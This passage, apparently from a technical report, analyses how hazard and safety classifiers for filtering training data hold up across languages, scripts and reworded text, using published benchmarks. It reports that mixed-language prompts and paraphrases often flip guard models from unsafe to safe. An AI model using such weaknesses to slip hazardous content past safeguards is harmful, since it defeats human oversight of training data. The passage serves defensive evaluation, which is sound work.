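The fact that quality scores transfer between languages is only weak evidence that hazard scores will too. Page layout can reveal an online shop in any language, but it is almost no help in detecting whether a paper contains a dangerous method. The correlations also mostly reflect ordinary pages. Two classifiers' scores could correlate at 0.88 over a whole corpus even if the classifiers chose entirely different pages for the top 0.1%, where a hazard filter has to be accurate.

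Pooling may make a classifier less influenced by fluent wording. The French classifier scored a grammatical but meaningless French text at 0.996, while the pooled classifier scored it at 0.020. In a larger test with 10,000 synthetic texts per language, the advantage was much smaller in Spanish and absent in Chinese.

### Mixed-language and romanised text

Many documents contain more than one language. A Hindi forum post may use English technical terms, and a Russian paper may have an English abstract. Bansal and Mishra tested several classifiers on unsafe prompts that each switch between languages. Because every prompt is unsafe, readers can calculate recall from the published F1 scores.

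| Classifier | Parameters | Recall on mixed-language prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CREST, smaller version | 279 million | 87% |
| CREST, larger version | 560 million | 86% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, trained on 17 languages | 2.5 billion | 83% |
| LlamaGuard 3, supports 8 languages | 8 billion | 62% |
| DuoGuard, supports 29 languages | 500 million | 36% |

Neither a classifier's size nor the number of languages it officially supports protected it against mixed-language prompts. The test did not measure false alarms, which O'Brien and colleagues suspected in their English–French exercises. Its prompts also mix languages on purpose to get past safeguards. In ordinary documents, mixing may even help a filter, since both the keyword list and the student can recognise an English technical term in a Hindi page.

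Romanised text, such as Hindi typed in Latin letters, poses a different problem because the tokenizer splits it into pieces that appeared mainly in other languages in the encoder's training data. XLM-R may therefore represent a Hindi sentence well in Devanagari but badly in Latin letters. Neither Bansal and Mishra nor Turki and colleagues tested this. The gap matters most for forum posts and chat logs, where people often type this way.

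A developer could easily test for the script shortcut by using software to convert labelled documents from one script to the other. The words and the hazard stay the same, so any change in score comes from the script or from the encoder's trouble with the new spelling. If harmless documents score lower in Latin letters, the student may have learned the shortcut. The test would probably understate the difficulty of real romanised text, because people spell words less consistently than software does.

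## Multilingual labels and translation

A developer whose English-trained student does badly on Russian or Thai pages has three main ways to improve matters:

- Native labelling: the developer samples pages written in each language, the teacher labels them, and a student with a multilingual encoder trains on the labels.
- Translated training data: a translation system turns the labelled English documents into each language. Every translation keeps the label of its original, and a multilingual student trains on the result.
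- Translating first: the developer keeps the English student and translates each page of the corpus into English before the student scores it.

### What each method costs

With native labelling or translated training data, the developer runs a large model once for each language and runs only the small student on the whole corpus. If the developer translates the corpus first, a translation system has to process every page.

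The 2PD rule, which estimates the compute needed to read text, gives a rough comparison. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) used small students to score multilingual web pages for educational quality, and the pages averaged 690 tokens. The table assumes a billion pages of that length, a 70-billion-parameter teacher, and an 8-billion-parameter translation model that writes as many tokens as it reads. The multilingual student has 560 million parameters and the English one has 395 million.

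| Method | Operations per language, once | Operations over a billion pages |
|---|---|---|
| Native labelling of 1 million pages | 9.7 × 10¹⁹ | 7.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Translating 200,000 training documents | 4.4 × 10¹⁸ | 7.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Translating first | None | 2.3 × 10²² |

Translating first would take about 29 times as much computation as running a multilingual student, and nearly three quarters of the computation O'Brien and colleagues used to train their language model.

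Measured running times also support this. Ali and colleagues' student models scored about 11,000 pages a minute on a single A100, a common data-centre chip, so a billion pages would take about 1,500 hours on one chip. The encoder takes up most of that time, so a developer who already runs such a pipeline for quality could add a hazard classifier to the same encoder with little extra computation. Langlais and colleagues report that Celadon scores 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, while Llama 3.1 8B takes 3.4 hours. At that rate, Llama would need 34,000 hours for a billion passages, and longer if it also had to write out a translation of each one.

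Most of the cost of translating web pages into English before classifying them comes from a few languages. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a toxicity study led by researchers at Meta, lists the number of pages in the web corpus FineWeb2 for each of 17 languages. Of the 2.46 billion pages in total, 89% are in Russian, German, Spanish, French, Italian or Portuguese. Kannada has 2.3 million pages and Amharic only 280,355. Translating every Amharic page into English would cost little more than translating the 200,000 training documents into Amharic.

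### When translating first wins

*Translate, then Detect* tests the method on comments, tweets and similar short texts that people had labelled toxic or harmless. It uses eight open toxicity classifiers, all fine-tuned encoders, and five translation systems. For each language, it compares the best classifier on the original text with the best combination of translation system and English classifier.

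They also separated native classifiers by training data. Some were trained on the same collection that supplied the test texts, and others on different text, which is the usual situation when a developer uses a ready-made classifier. The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Language | Original text, similar training data | Original text, other training data | Translated into English |
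|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.88 | None | 0.99 |
| Arabic | None | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Italian | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese | None | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Thai | None | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | None | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Native classifiers did much better when trained on similar data. In the six languages with all three figures, their AUC averaged 0.90 with similar training data and 0.78 with other data, compared with 0.89 after translation. Translating first therefore closed nearly all of the gap, but it did not improve on a native classifier trained on similar data.

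The paper's headline figure is less reliable. Translating first beat classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages, and classifiers trained on similar data in three of seven. But four of the 13 wins are in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, where the winning AUC is between 0.44 and 0.49, worse than guessing. Hindi and Hebrew are also below 0.5, with and without translation. The texts in all five Indian languages came from one collection, so its labels may not match what the classifiers treat as toxic, but the researchers do not explain the result. Without the five Indian languages and Hebrew, translating first won in nine of the remaining ten.

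The comparison also favours translation slightly, because the researchers chose the best combination on the test texts and had more combinations to choose from when they translated. When they used the same multilingual classifier with and without translation, translating first still gave better results in 12 of 16 languages, again counting languages with an AUC below 0.5.

With the classifiers fixed, translating first helped more when an automatic score of translation quality was higher and when more pages were available in the language. Both relationships were stronger for NLLB, a system built only for translation, than for the general language models. GPT-4o was the best translator for nine languages and NLLB for none. Part of the trend with page count may come from faulty test data, since the six languages with an AUC below 0.5 are among the seven with the fewest pages. The seventh, Amharic,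 goes against the trend, with the fewest pages of all but the highest AUC after translation. The researchers do not explain this result, which is based on 1,501 texts.

A translation system can also refuse to translate dangerous text. This happened with Llama 3.1 8B on toxic comments, and fine-tuning the model for translation reduced refusals in every language. The fine-tuning raised AUC in 11 of 17 languages, mostly widely used ones, but made results worse in some of the less common languages.

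In a hazard filter, refusals could do more damage. The English student would receive a polite apology instead of the page, score it as harmless, and let the original through. If the translator refuses a share ρ of hazardous pages and the student catches a share r of the rest, then

recall = (1 − ρ) · r

With ρ = 10% and r = 90%, recall falls to 81%. If the developer removed every page that the translator refused, recall would rise to ρ + (1 − ρ) · r, or 91%, but some harmless pages would also be lost.

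Translation might harm a hazard filter less than a toxicity filter, because tone and slang are harder to translate than materials, quantities and steps. But one mistranslated technical term can hide the subject of a passage, and papers are much longer than the comments in this test.

### How reliable teachers are outside English

No one appears to have published a language-by-language comparison of a teacher's hazard labels with native speakers' labels. The most detailed evidence on teachers comes from Ali and colleagues and concerns educational quality. They had three people score each of 511 English web pages from 0 to 5, and translated the pages into 35 European languages. Several language models then scored the translations, following instructions in English.

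Nearly all the models ranked the pages about equally well in every language. Llama 3.3 70B, the teacher that O'Brien and colleagues used, was among the three best. The clear exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose performance varied more between languages. The even smaller Llama 3.2 3B did badly in all of them.

People scored the English originals, but no native speaker scored web pages originally written in any of the other 34 or so languages. Translation systems write standard prose, whereas native pages contain dialect, slang and spelling mistakes. The study therefore shows that a large teacher gives much the same score to a page and its translation, but not that it would agree with Finnish readers about Finnish pages. The main test also covers no language from Africa or South Asia.

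*Translate, then Detect* does compare a language model's labels with human labels on native text, but the model is again Llama 3.1 8B. In six of seven less common languages, its toxicity labels were more accurate from English translations than from the original text. Limited ability in those languages would explain this. However, if the seven are the languages with the fewest pages, they include all six with an AUC below 0.5, so the comparison is of little use.

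*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware AI on its classifier of unsafe prompts, describes a trial in which a language model checked whether Amharic translations had kept the meaning of harmful English prompts. The model rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found to be accurate. The trial was tiny and tested translation checking, not hazard labelling, but a model that misjudges meaning so often would be a poor teacher for a distilled classifier.

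Even a good teacher's positive labels are mostly wrong when hazardous pages are rare. Suppose one page in 1,000 is hazardous, and the teacher catches 90% of hazardous pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million pages, it would flag 900 correctly and 9,990 incorrectly, so only about 8% of its positive labels would be right. If its false-positive rate were 2% in a less familiar language, only about 4% would be right. A developer would need to have an expert or another model check these labels before training on them.

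Hazard classifiers also need many more labelled pages than quality classifiers. Ali and colleagues found that their student model for quality stopped improving at about 500,000 labelled pages, or some 14,000 per language. At the same prevalence of one in 1,000, about 14 of the pages in each language would be hazardous.

Native labels cannot make up for a weak encoder either. Ali and colleagues left their encoder unchanged, and on average their student models matched the human scores slightly better than the teachers did. The students did notably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque, probably because the encoder had seen little text in those languages.

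### Native labels from the wrong kind of text

A developer can have labels in the right language and still train on the wrong documents. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the toxicity filter for Apertus, a family of open language models from Switzerland. The filter covers nine of the 1,811 languages in the models' training text: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese.

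For each language, the developers trained a separate two-layer network on XLM-R's output and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores. They exempted code, mathematics and two English collections that an education filter had already selected.

The labels came from ToxicCommons, the books and newspapers that Arnett and colleagues had labelled to train Celadon. For Chinese, the Apertus developers also used comments from the SWSR dataset, which are labelled for toxicity related to sexuality. Toxic passages were scarce, so they counted a passage as toxic if its total score was above 0, even if it had only the mildest score for a single kind of content. They then discarded harmless passages until each language had as many harmless passages as toxic ones.

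Most of this material does not resemble web text. Arnett and colleagues stress that public-domain sources differ from the web in form and content, and their web-trained classifier did badly on such text. The Apertus developers did the reverse, applying classifiers trained on old prose to modern web pages. They chose each classifier by its accuracy on a tenth of the balanced labelled data, and report no test on human-labelled web pages.

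The teacher model is another weakness. Langlais and colleagues identify it as Llama 3.1 8B, which was the least consistent across languages of the models Ali and colleagues compared. It is also oversensitive to violence, so the 5% of web pages that Apertus removed may include a lot of war reporting and crime news, although nobody has published a count.

Training a separate network for each language also makes poor use of scarce labels. Ali and colleagues found that a single student trained on all 35 languages did almost as well in each language as a student trained on that language alone. For a hazard filter with a few dozen hazardous examples per language, a single student trained on all the languages would be the better choice.

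### Translated training data in 46 languages

The most extensive test of translated training data is HaloGuard 1.0, which screens prompts to chatbots. Astroware AI began with synthetic English prompts, many of them in pairs, one harmful and one harmless, with the same topic and similar vocabulary. It then translated both the harmful and the harmless prompts into 46 languages. For an earlier version, it had translated only the harmful prompts, and that classifier learned to treat a prompt's script as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

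Translation caused errors of its own, and the company added several automatic checks:

- One translator answered a prompt in Swahili with a refusal, which a check for English refusals missed, so the refusal entered the data with a harmless label. The company then compared every translation with 16 typical refusals, using an encoder that matches meanings across languages.
- Some models repeated themselves instead of translating, especially in Yoruba. A filter removed texts with too many repeated words or phrases.
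- A language model checked that harmful prompts had not become milder. After the Amharic trial, the company switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so some of the languages with the poorest translations had no automatic check of meaning.

Refusals removed about 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in most languages. In the released data, harmful prompts make up 45% of the English examples and between 25% and 36% in the other language groups, although the report describes the balance of harmful and safe examples as roughly one to one in each language. The classifier was still trained on both labels in every language, which prevents the simplest form of the script shortcut.

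The company tested the classifier on PolyGuardPrompts, other researchers' benchmark of prompts and responses in 17 languages. In a second report, *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe a classifier of chatbot responses and test it on the same benchmark. They trained it on PolyGuardMix, a collection of conversations in the same 17 languages, some of them translated. The table covers the smaller version of HaloGuard 1.0 and the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0, both with 0.8 billion parameters.

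| Language | 1.0, false positives | 1.0, false negatives | 2.0, false positives | 2.0, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Ten other European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 12.8% | 22.2% |

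The false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier misses, or 100% minus recall. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives its rates by language group and presents them as results of an internal test separate from PolyGuardPrompts. But the overall averages match the group figures, within rounding, if the groups contain exactly the benchmark's 17 languages, with Hindi as the only Indian language and Thai as the only Southeast Asian one. Lenin and colleagues group the languages this way and say they follow the first report. The two sets of figures therefore probably come from the same test, in which case their agreement, which the company finds reassuring, does not corroborate either set.

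The first report also makes the classifier look worse in most languages than it is, because it compares their false-positive rates with an English rate of 4.3% that comes from seven other benchmarks. On the same benchmark, the English rate is 22.1%. The Arabic and Chinese rates are about the same, and the rates for the European languages are lower. False positives are concentrated in Hindi and Thai, where the classifier flags about two thirds of harmless prompts. The 4-billion-parameter version still flags 61% in Hindi and 53% in Thai.

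The company suggests that results were worse in Indian and Southeast Asian languages because these had the smallest shares of harmful training examples. In its own figures, however, their shares (29% and 30%) were larger than those for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25%) and European languages (27%). Poor translations in the training data or the benchmark are at least as likely a cause. Bansal and Mishra's classifier, which had no Thai training data, also had trouble telling harmful from harmless Thai prompts.

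No outside group appears to have published a check of either classifier, although anyone can download them. The second classifier's reported score on PolyGuardPrompts may be inflated, because Lenin and colleagues had already used its mistakes on that benchmark to create more training data. Thirty of the 46 languages in the first classifier's training data, including all seven African ones, have no published error rates.

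A hazard filter would probably have fewer false alarms on ordinary web pages than these classifiers have on prompts, because the benchmark contains many harmless requests that sound harmful. The difference between languages is more likely to remain on web pages, because it comes from the encoder and the translations.

### What translation cannot supply

A student classifier whose non-English training data is translated from English is trained only on what the English sample contained. If a dangerous method appears only in Russian journals, translating more English papers will not add it. Translation also will not reproduce the layout of a Russian patent or the conventions of a Thai message board.

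Translation systems also rarely produce the folk names, brand names or abbreviations that local speakers may use for a disease, chemical or piece of equipment. HaloGuard's translators had instructions to write Hindi in Devanagari, never in Latin letters, so their output lacks the romanized Hindi common in chats. Each translated prompt is also in a single language, and the company acknowledges that it only partly covers mixed-language text.

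Translating pages into English before classifying them works better for native sources, because it starts from the real page. It still depends on the translator handling the local term correctly, and on the English student recognising a topic that may have been missing from its training sample. The student can learn such a topic only from labelled native text, and only if the developer finds examples.

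A test set of translated English documents will not reveal the student's lower recall on subjects missing from the English sample. Suppose 80% of the hazardous pages in a language cover subjects found in the English sample, and the student catches 90% of these but only half of the others. Its true recall is 82%, but the translated test set would show 90%.

### Widely used and rarely written languages

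For languages with plenty of text, such as Spanish, Russian and German, the evidence favours labelling pages in the original language and training a multilingual student. In the toxicity tests, classifiers trained on similar native-language data did as well as classifiers run on translated text, and they don't require translating billions of pages. Large teachers also seem consistent across European languages, at least on translated pages.

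Translated training data can help with the shortage of hazardous examples. The developer could translate both hazardous and harmless English documents, train a first student on them, and use it to find pages originally written in the target language for the teacher to label. These pages would contain a larger share of hazardous text than a random sample, so a smaller share of the teacher's positive labels would be wrong. The developer should also add some random pages, or the sample will omit hazardous text that the first student cannot recognise. No one appears to have tested this combination on hazardous text.

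The number of speakers is a poor guide to which languages belong in this group. Hindi has far more speakers than Ukrainian but fewer than half as many pages in FineWeb2, and both HaloGuard classifiers did badly on Hindi. Until someone has tested a teacher on native Hindi pages, a developer has little reason to trust its labels for them.

For languages with little written text, translating the text before classifying it is the most practical choice. The corpora are small enough to translate with the best system available, and the developer needs no labels in the language. But the evidence that this works is weak. It comes largely from one unexplained result in Amharic, and translation is usually least reliable for these languages. Because there is so little text, people can review the pages a filter flags. If a filter flagged 1% of FineWeb2's Amharic pages, an Amharic speaker would have about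 2,800 pages to read.

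## Reworded text

The same content can appear in different words within one language. A lecturer may explain a paper's method in plainer English, or a journalist may retell it for general readers. Both are examples of paraphrase shift if the hazardous content remains, and a student model that flags only one version has made a mistake.

### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of document pairs with the same content that fall on different sides of the threshold. For n pairs, where x_i and x_i′ are two versions of the same content, s is the student's score and t is the threshold,

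flip rate = (1/n) · Σ 1[(s(x_i) ≥ t) ≠ (s(x_i′) ≥ t)], summed over the n pairs

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they agree. Here are invented scores for five pairs.

| Pair | Original | Rewrite | Flips at 0.5 | Flips at 0.0105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous A | 0.94 | 0.71 | No | No |
| Hazardous B | 0.88 | 0.30 | Yes | No |
| Hazardous C | 0.62 | 0.008 | Yes | Yes |
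| Harmless D | 0.004 | 0.020 | No | Yes |
| Harmless E | 0.003 | 0.002 | No | No |

The flip rate is 40% at both thresholds, but the flips have different effects. At 0.5, both flips let a hazardous rewrite into the corpus. At 0.0105, the threshold that O'Brien and colleagues used, one flip lets in a hazardous rewrite and the other removes a harmless one. Developers should therefore count the two directions separately. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tests how adding retrieved documents to a user's question affects prompt-safety classifiers. It counts flips in one direction as well as reporting an overall flip rate.

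Recall can stay the same even when many decisions flip. Among hazardous pairs, let L be the share that the student flags only in the original and G the share that it flags only in the rewrite. The flip rate is L + G, while recall on the rewrites is recall on the originals minus L plus G. If L and G are both 10%, recall does not change, but the student's decision flips for one pair in five. A low flip rate does not guarantee quality, since a student that flags nothing has a flip rate of zero.

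### When the label should change

Some rewrites drop the hazardous detail, and a lower score from the student is then correct. For example, a news story may report that a laboratory grew a dangerous microbe without explaining how. Counting the original and such a rewrite as a flip would understate a good student's robustness.

Whether the detail survives depends largely on the kind of rewrite. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve instructions for having a language model turn web pages into new training text. The table below lists six of them. The effects in the last column are guesses based on what each instruction asks for, since nobody appears to have measured them.

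| Instruction | What the model has to write | Probable effect on hazardous detail |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | Clear steps, numbered where appropriate | Keeps it, and may make it easier to follow |
| Distil | A shorter text with the essential facts and technical terms | Keeps most of it |
| FAQ | Questions and answers, from basic to advanced | Keeps some of it |
| Summarise | A summary that can stand alone | Often drops it |
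| Maths | A word problem with a worked solution | Drops most of it |
| Continue | New text that carries on in the same style | Leaves out the original's, but may add some of the model's own |

Copying the original's label onto every rewrite is therefore risky. O'Brien and colleagues' training set has almost exactly three hazardous rewrites for each hazardous paper, which suggests that the rewrites inherited the papers' labels. An exam question based on a hazardous paper would then count as hazardous even if it asked only for the name of a virus family, and the student would learn to flag similar questions. A developer could instead have the teacher check whether each rewrite keeps the original's materials, quantities and steps, and relabel it if it does not.

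### How reworded text gets into a corpus

People often reword text without any thought of filters. Students post lecture notes, teachers write exam questions based on papers, and news sites retell each other's stories. Developers of language models now also produce very large amounts of reworded text because they are running short of good web pages. In an early example, *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. According to Niklaus and colleagues, the developers of a later corpus, Nemotron-CC, rephrased two trillion tokens.

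Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, to rewrite pages from FineWeb as tutorials, FAQs, tables and maths problems. The resulting open collection, FinePhrase, contains 1.35 billion texts and 486 billion tokens, nearly as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to train their model. Niklaus and colleagues did not filter by topic. If one text in 10,000 were hazardous (an invented rate), FinePhrase would contain 135,000 hazardous texts.

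The texts average about 360 tokens, so each gives a student fairly little information. A keyword list is also more likely to miss a short text.

Rewriting can also bring back pages that developers used to discard for poor quality. Niklaus and colleagues trained a model half on good pages and half on rewrites of pages with very low scores for educational value. It averaged 12.99 on their tests, compared with 11.82 for a model trained only on the good pages. Developers therefore have a reason to rewrite bad pages instead of dropping them. A rambling forum post about a dangerous method, which a quality filter would once have incidentally removed, could return to the training data as a clear tutorial.

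Several versions of one page also give the same content several chances to get through. Suppose a student catches 90% of hazardous texts, and a corpus contains a hazardous page and four rewrites that all keep the hazard. If the student's mistakes were independent, at least one version would get through 41% of the time. In practice, a student that misses one version will tend to miss the others, so the figure should be between 10% and 41%.

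### How classifiers score reworded text

No one appears to have published a comparison of a hazard classifier's scores on original pages and on machine rewrites of them. The closest evidence concerns guard models, classifiers that screen a chatbot's input or output. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models on responses that a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. The same language model then paraphrased each response and judged which paraphrases kept the meaning.

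The guard models give each response a probability of being safe, so a low score means danger, the reverse of a hazard score. Pinneri and Louizos sorted the original responses by score into clearly unsafe (up to 0.25), unclear, and clearly safe (0.75 or more). The table gives the share of responses in each group for which at least one paraphrase scored on the other side of 0.5 from the original.

| Guard model | Parameters | Clearly unsafe | Unclear | Clearly safe |
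|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 8 billion | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.3% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 1 billion | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 8 billion | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 2 billion | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.5% |

Paraphrasing often changed a guard model's label from unsafe to safe, the change that would matter most to a hazard filter. Of the responses that a model had confidently labelled unsafe, between a third and three quarters had at least one paraphrase that it labelled safe. Changes from safe to unsafe were rare.

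These figures count responses with at least one flip among their paraphrases, so they are bound to be higher than flip rates for single pairs. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of flipping, a response with ten paraphrases would have a 40% chance of at least one flip. Some of the groups also seem to be small. For example, the 35.7% for the smaller Granite model would fit 5 responses out of 14, and the 53.1% for the smaller ShieldGemma would fit 17 out of 32.

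Some flips may also be correct, because a paraphrase can soften a hateful remark. Pinneri and Louizos tested their judge of meaning on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At their chosen cut-off, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were similar enough. The judge was probably more precise in use, because only about a quarter of the benchmark pairs were equivalent. If nine in ten of the generated paraphrases were faithful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 98%. Even then, there would be about an 18% chance that a set of ten accepted paraphrases included at least one unfaithful one, and a single one is enough to count as a flip.

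Other examples are harder to dismiss. LLaMA Guard gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" 0.90. In another guard-model example, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98 and the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41. The refusals do not mean exactly the same thing, but both are harmless, and the word "unsafe" probably lowered the second score.

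A hazard classifier should flip less often on whole papers than guard models do on single sentences, because a paper contains many other clues. This advantage is smaller for texts as short as those in FinePhrase. The guard models flipped despite being several times larger than the usual student.

### Filtering before or after rewriting

A developer who rewrites web pages can run the hazard filter on the originals, the rewrites, or both. Filtering the originals first means that the student classifies the kind of text it was trained on, each page needs only one scan, and the developer doesn't rewrite pages that will be removed.

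Filtering after rewriting catches problems that the first scan cannot. The rewriting model may add hazardous details from its own knowledge, especially if its task is to continue a page. A hazardous page that the student missed in its original wording may also be easier to recognise once it is rewritten as a tutorial. Filtering only the rewrites also lets a developer keep harmless summaries of hazardous pages, which filtering the originals would have prevented.

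How much a second scan helps depends on the flip rate. Let m₁ be the share of hazardous pages that the student misses in the original, m₂ the share that it misses in the rewrite, and F the flip rate among these pairs. The share that it misses both times is

missed twice = (m₁ + m₂ − F) / 2

Suppose the student misses 10% of hazardous pages in their original wording and 20% when they are reworded. If the flip rate is 26%, as it would be with independent mistakes, only 2% of hazardous pages get past both scans. If it is 10%, the second scan catches none of the pages that the first one missed. Frequent flips make a single scan less dependable, but they also make a second scan worthwhile. The second scan adds false alarms, and the total can be as high as the sum of those from the two scans.

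Scanning text both before and after rewording is computationally feasible. Reading D tokens with a P-parameter model takes about 2PD operations, so a student with 395 million parameters could score all of FinePhrase with less than a quarter of the computation that SmolLM2 needed to write it. *RePro* (2025), which describes a method for recycling web pages, already filters both the original and rewritten pages for quality.

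The developer should also record which page each rewrite came from, so that if the student flags any version, the developer can remove or review all of them. This catches versions whose label flips, as long as the student flags at least one other version of the page, but a single false alarm can remove several harmless texts.

### Training on rewrites

The most direct remedy is augmentation, in which a language model rewrites labelled documents and the student trains on both versions. O'Brien and colleagues trained their student this way. No one appears to have published a comparison of the same hazard classifier trained with and without rewrites, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

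The student may learn the rewriting model's habits instead of becoming less sensitive to wording. When Niklaus and colleagues asked Qwen 3, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, for 10,000 maths problems based on web pages, 7,619 of its outputs opened with the same word, "Problem:". SmolLM2's outputs were much more varied, with 1,897 different openings. If a developer used a model like Qwen 3 to rewrite mainly hazardous documents, the student could learn to label text as hazardous because of its stock opening.

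*HaloGuard 1.0* describes two ways of making synthetic text less recognisable. The company had its model imitate the length, tone and vocabulary of real prompts, and write harmful and harmless prompts on the same subject in the same style. It then had some prompts rewritten to sound more human. The report doesn't measure the effect of either step. For documents, a developer could use several models for the rewriting and apply them equally to harmful and harmless text.

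The test set should contain rewrites by a model that produced none of the training data, and preferably some by people. Otherwise a student that has learned one model's style will appear robust to rewording in general.

All versions of a document also have to go into the same split of the data, as they did in O'Brien and colleagues' sample. If a developer had four versions of every document and randomly assigned 80% of all versions to training, 99% of test documents would have at least one other version in the training set. Recall on the test set would then be weak evidence of recall on new documents.

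*HaloGuard 1.0* applies this rule to everything derived from one idea: the base prompt, its harmless counterpart, and all their variants and translations. A fixed calculation assigns the whole family to training, evaluation or testing. Removing duplicate strings would not be enough, because the versions are different strings. Web pages are harder to group because nobody has recorded which news stories retell the same paper. A developer would first have to find these groups, for example by comparing the encoder's output for different pages.

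### Penalising different scores

Training on rewrites gives the student the right label for each version separately. A consistency loss directly penalises the difference between versions. For an original x and a faithful rewrite x′, the developer could minimise

L_total = L_label + λ · |s(x) − s(x′)|

Here L_label measures errors against the labels, and λ sets the weight of the consistency term. The consistency term doesn't need labels, so the developer can also apply it to unlabelled pages. It would be useless by itself for training a new student, which could reduce it to zero by giving every document the same score.

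Pinneri and Louizos used a version without labels to fine-tune guard models that already worked. For n versions of a response with safety scores p_i, their loss is

L = (1/n) · Σ |p_i − p̂|, summed over the n versions

where p̂ is a common target. With two versions and their mean as the target, this is half the difference between the scores.

The choice of target turned out to matter. Taking the mean produced few flips, but partly by pushing all scores towards "safe", and it lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of responses labelled by people. The median lowered accuracy too. Pinneri and Louizos therefore designed a target that depends on the spread of the scores:

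1. Convert each score to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).
2. Use the quartiles to check whether the scores have a long tail on one side.
3. If a few versions look much safer than the rest, set the target near the 25th percentile. If a few look much less safe, set it near the 75th. If the spread is even, use about the 40th.

For example, five versions might have safety scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90. The mean (0.37) is above the median (0.15) because the scores have a long tail on the safe side. The new target is therefore the 25th percentile, 0.12, and training pulls the two high scores down towards it.

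The researchers compared each guard model before and after this training, which isolates the method's effect better than most work in this area. The flip figures below are averages over the clearly unsafe, unclear and clearly safe groups.

| Guard model | Flips before | Flips after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8 billion | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
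| LLaMA Guard 3, 1 billion | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8 billion | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2 billion | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

Flips fell in all six models, and accuracy rose in five. But the flip figures are hard to interpret, because each model's own scores determine how responses are grouped, and training changes those scores. In the paper, temperature scaling cut ShieldGemma's flip rate in the unclear group from 50% to 3% just by moving responses between groups. It changed no decisions, because dividing every log-odds value by the same number cannot move a score across 0.5. Developers of hazard classifiers should calculate the flip rate over a fixed set of pairs.

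The gains carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles. Pinneri and Louizos had responses rewritten as Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk, none of which had appeared in training. Flips fell for all six models in the clearly unsafe group but rose for three in the clearly safe group, including the larger Granite model, where they went from 18.9% to 26.9%. This is a severe test, because pirate talk differs from normal speech much more than ordinary lecture notes differ from a paper.

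For hazard filters, the main weakness of a target without labels is that it follows the majority of the student's scores. Suppose the student flags one version of a hazardous document and misses the other four. The one low safety score forms a tail, the target moves to the safe end, and training pushes the student to score the flagged version as safe too. When the developer knows the label, it is a better target than any average of the student's own scores.

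### Same vocabulary, opposite labels

A student trained to label every version of a text the same way can still rely on alarming words that appear in all of them. One remedy is to add pairs of texts to the training data that share most of their words but should get opposite labels. The shared words then can't predict the label, so the student has to use whatever distinguishes the two texts.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) developed this idea in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They revised documents just enough to reverse the correct label. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, classifiers trained on the original documents failed on the revised ones, and vice versa. Gardner and colleagues (2020) applied the same principle to testing. They built contrast sets by making small changes to test examples that alter the correct label, to show where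 a classifier's decision boundary lies.

Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, tested how such pairs affect classifiers of sexism and hate speech. They replaced half of the hate speech training data and a quarter of the sexism data with edited texts, keeping the total amount the same so that extra data could not explain any difference. Classifiers trained with human edits did worse on test texts from the original source but better on nearly all texts from other sources, so testing only on the original source would have made the pairs look harmful.

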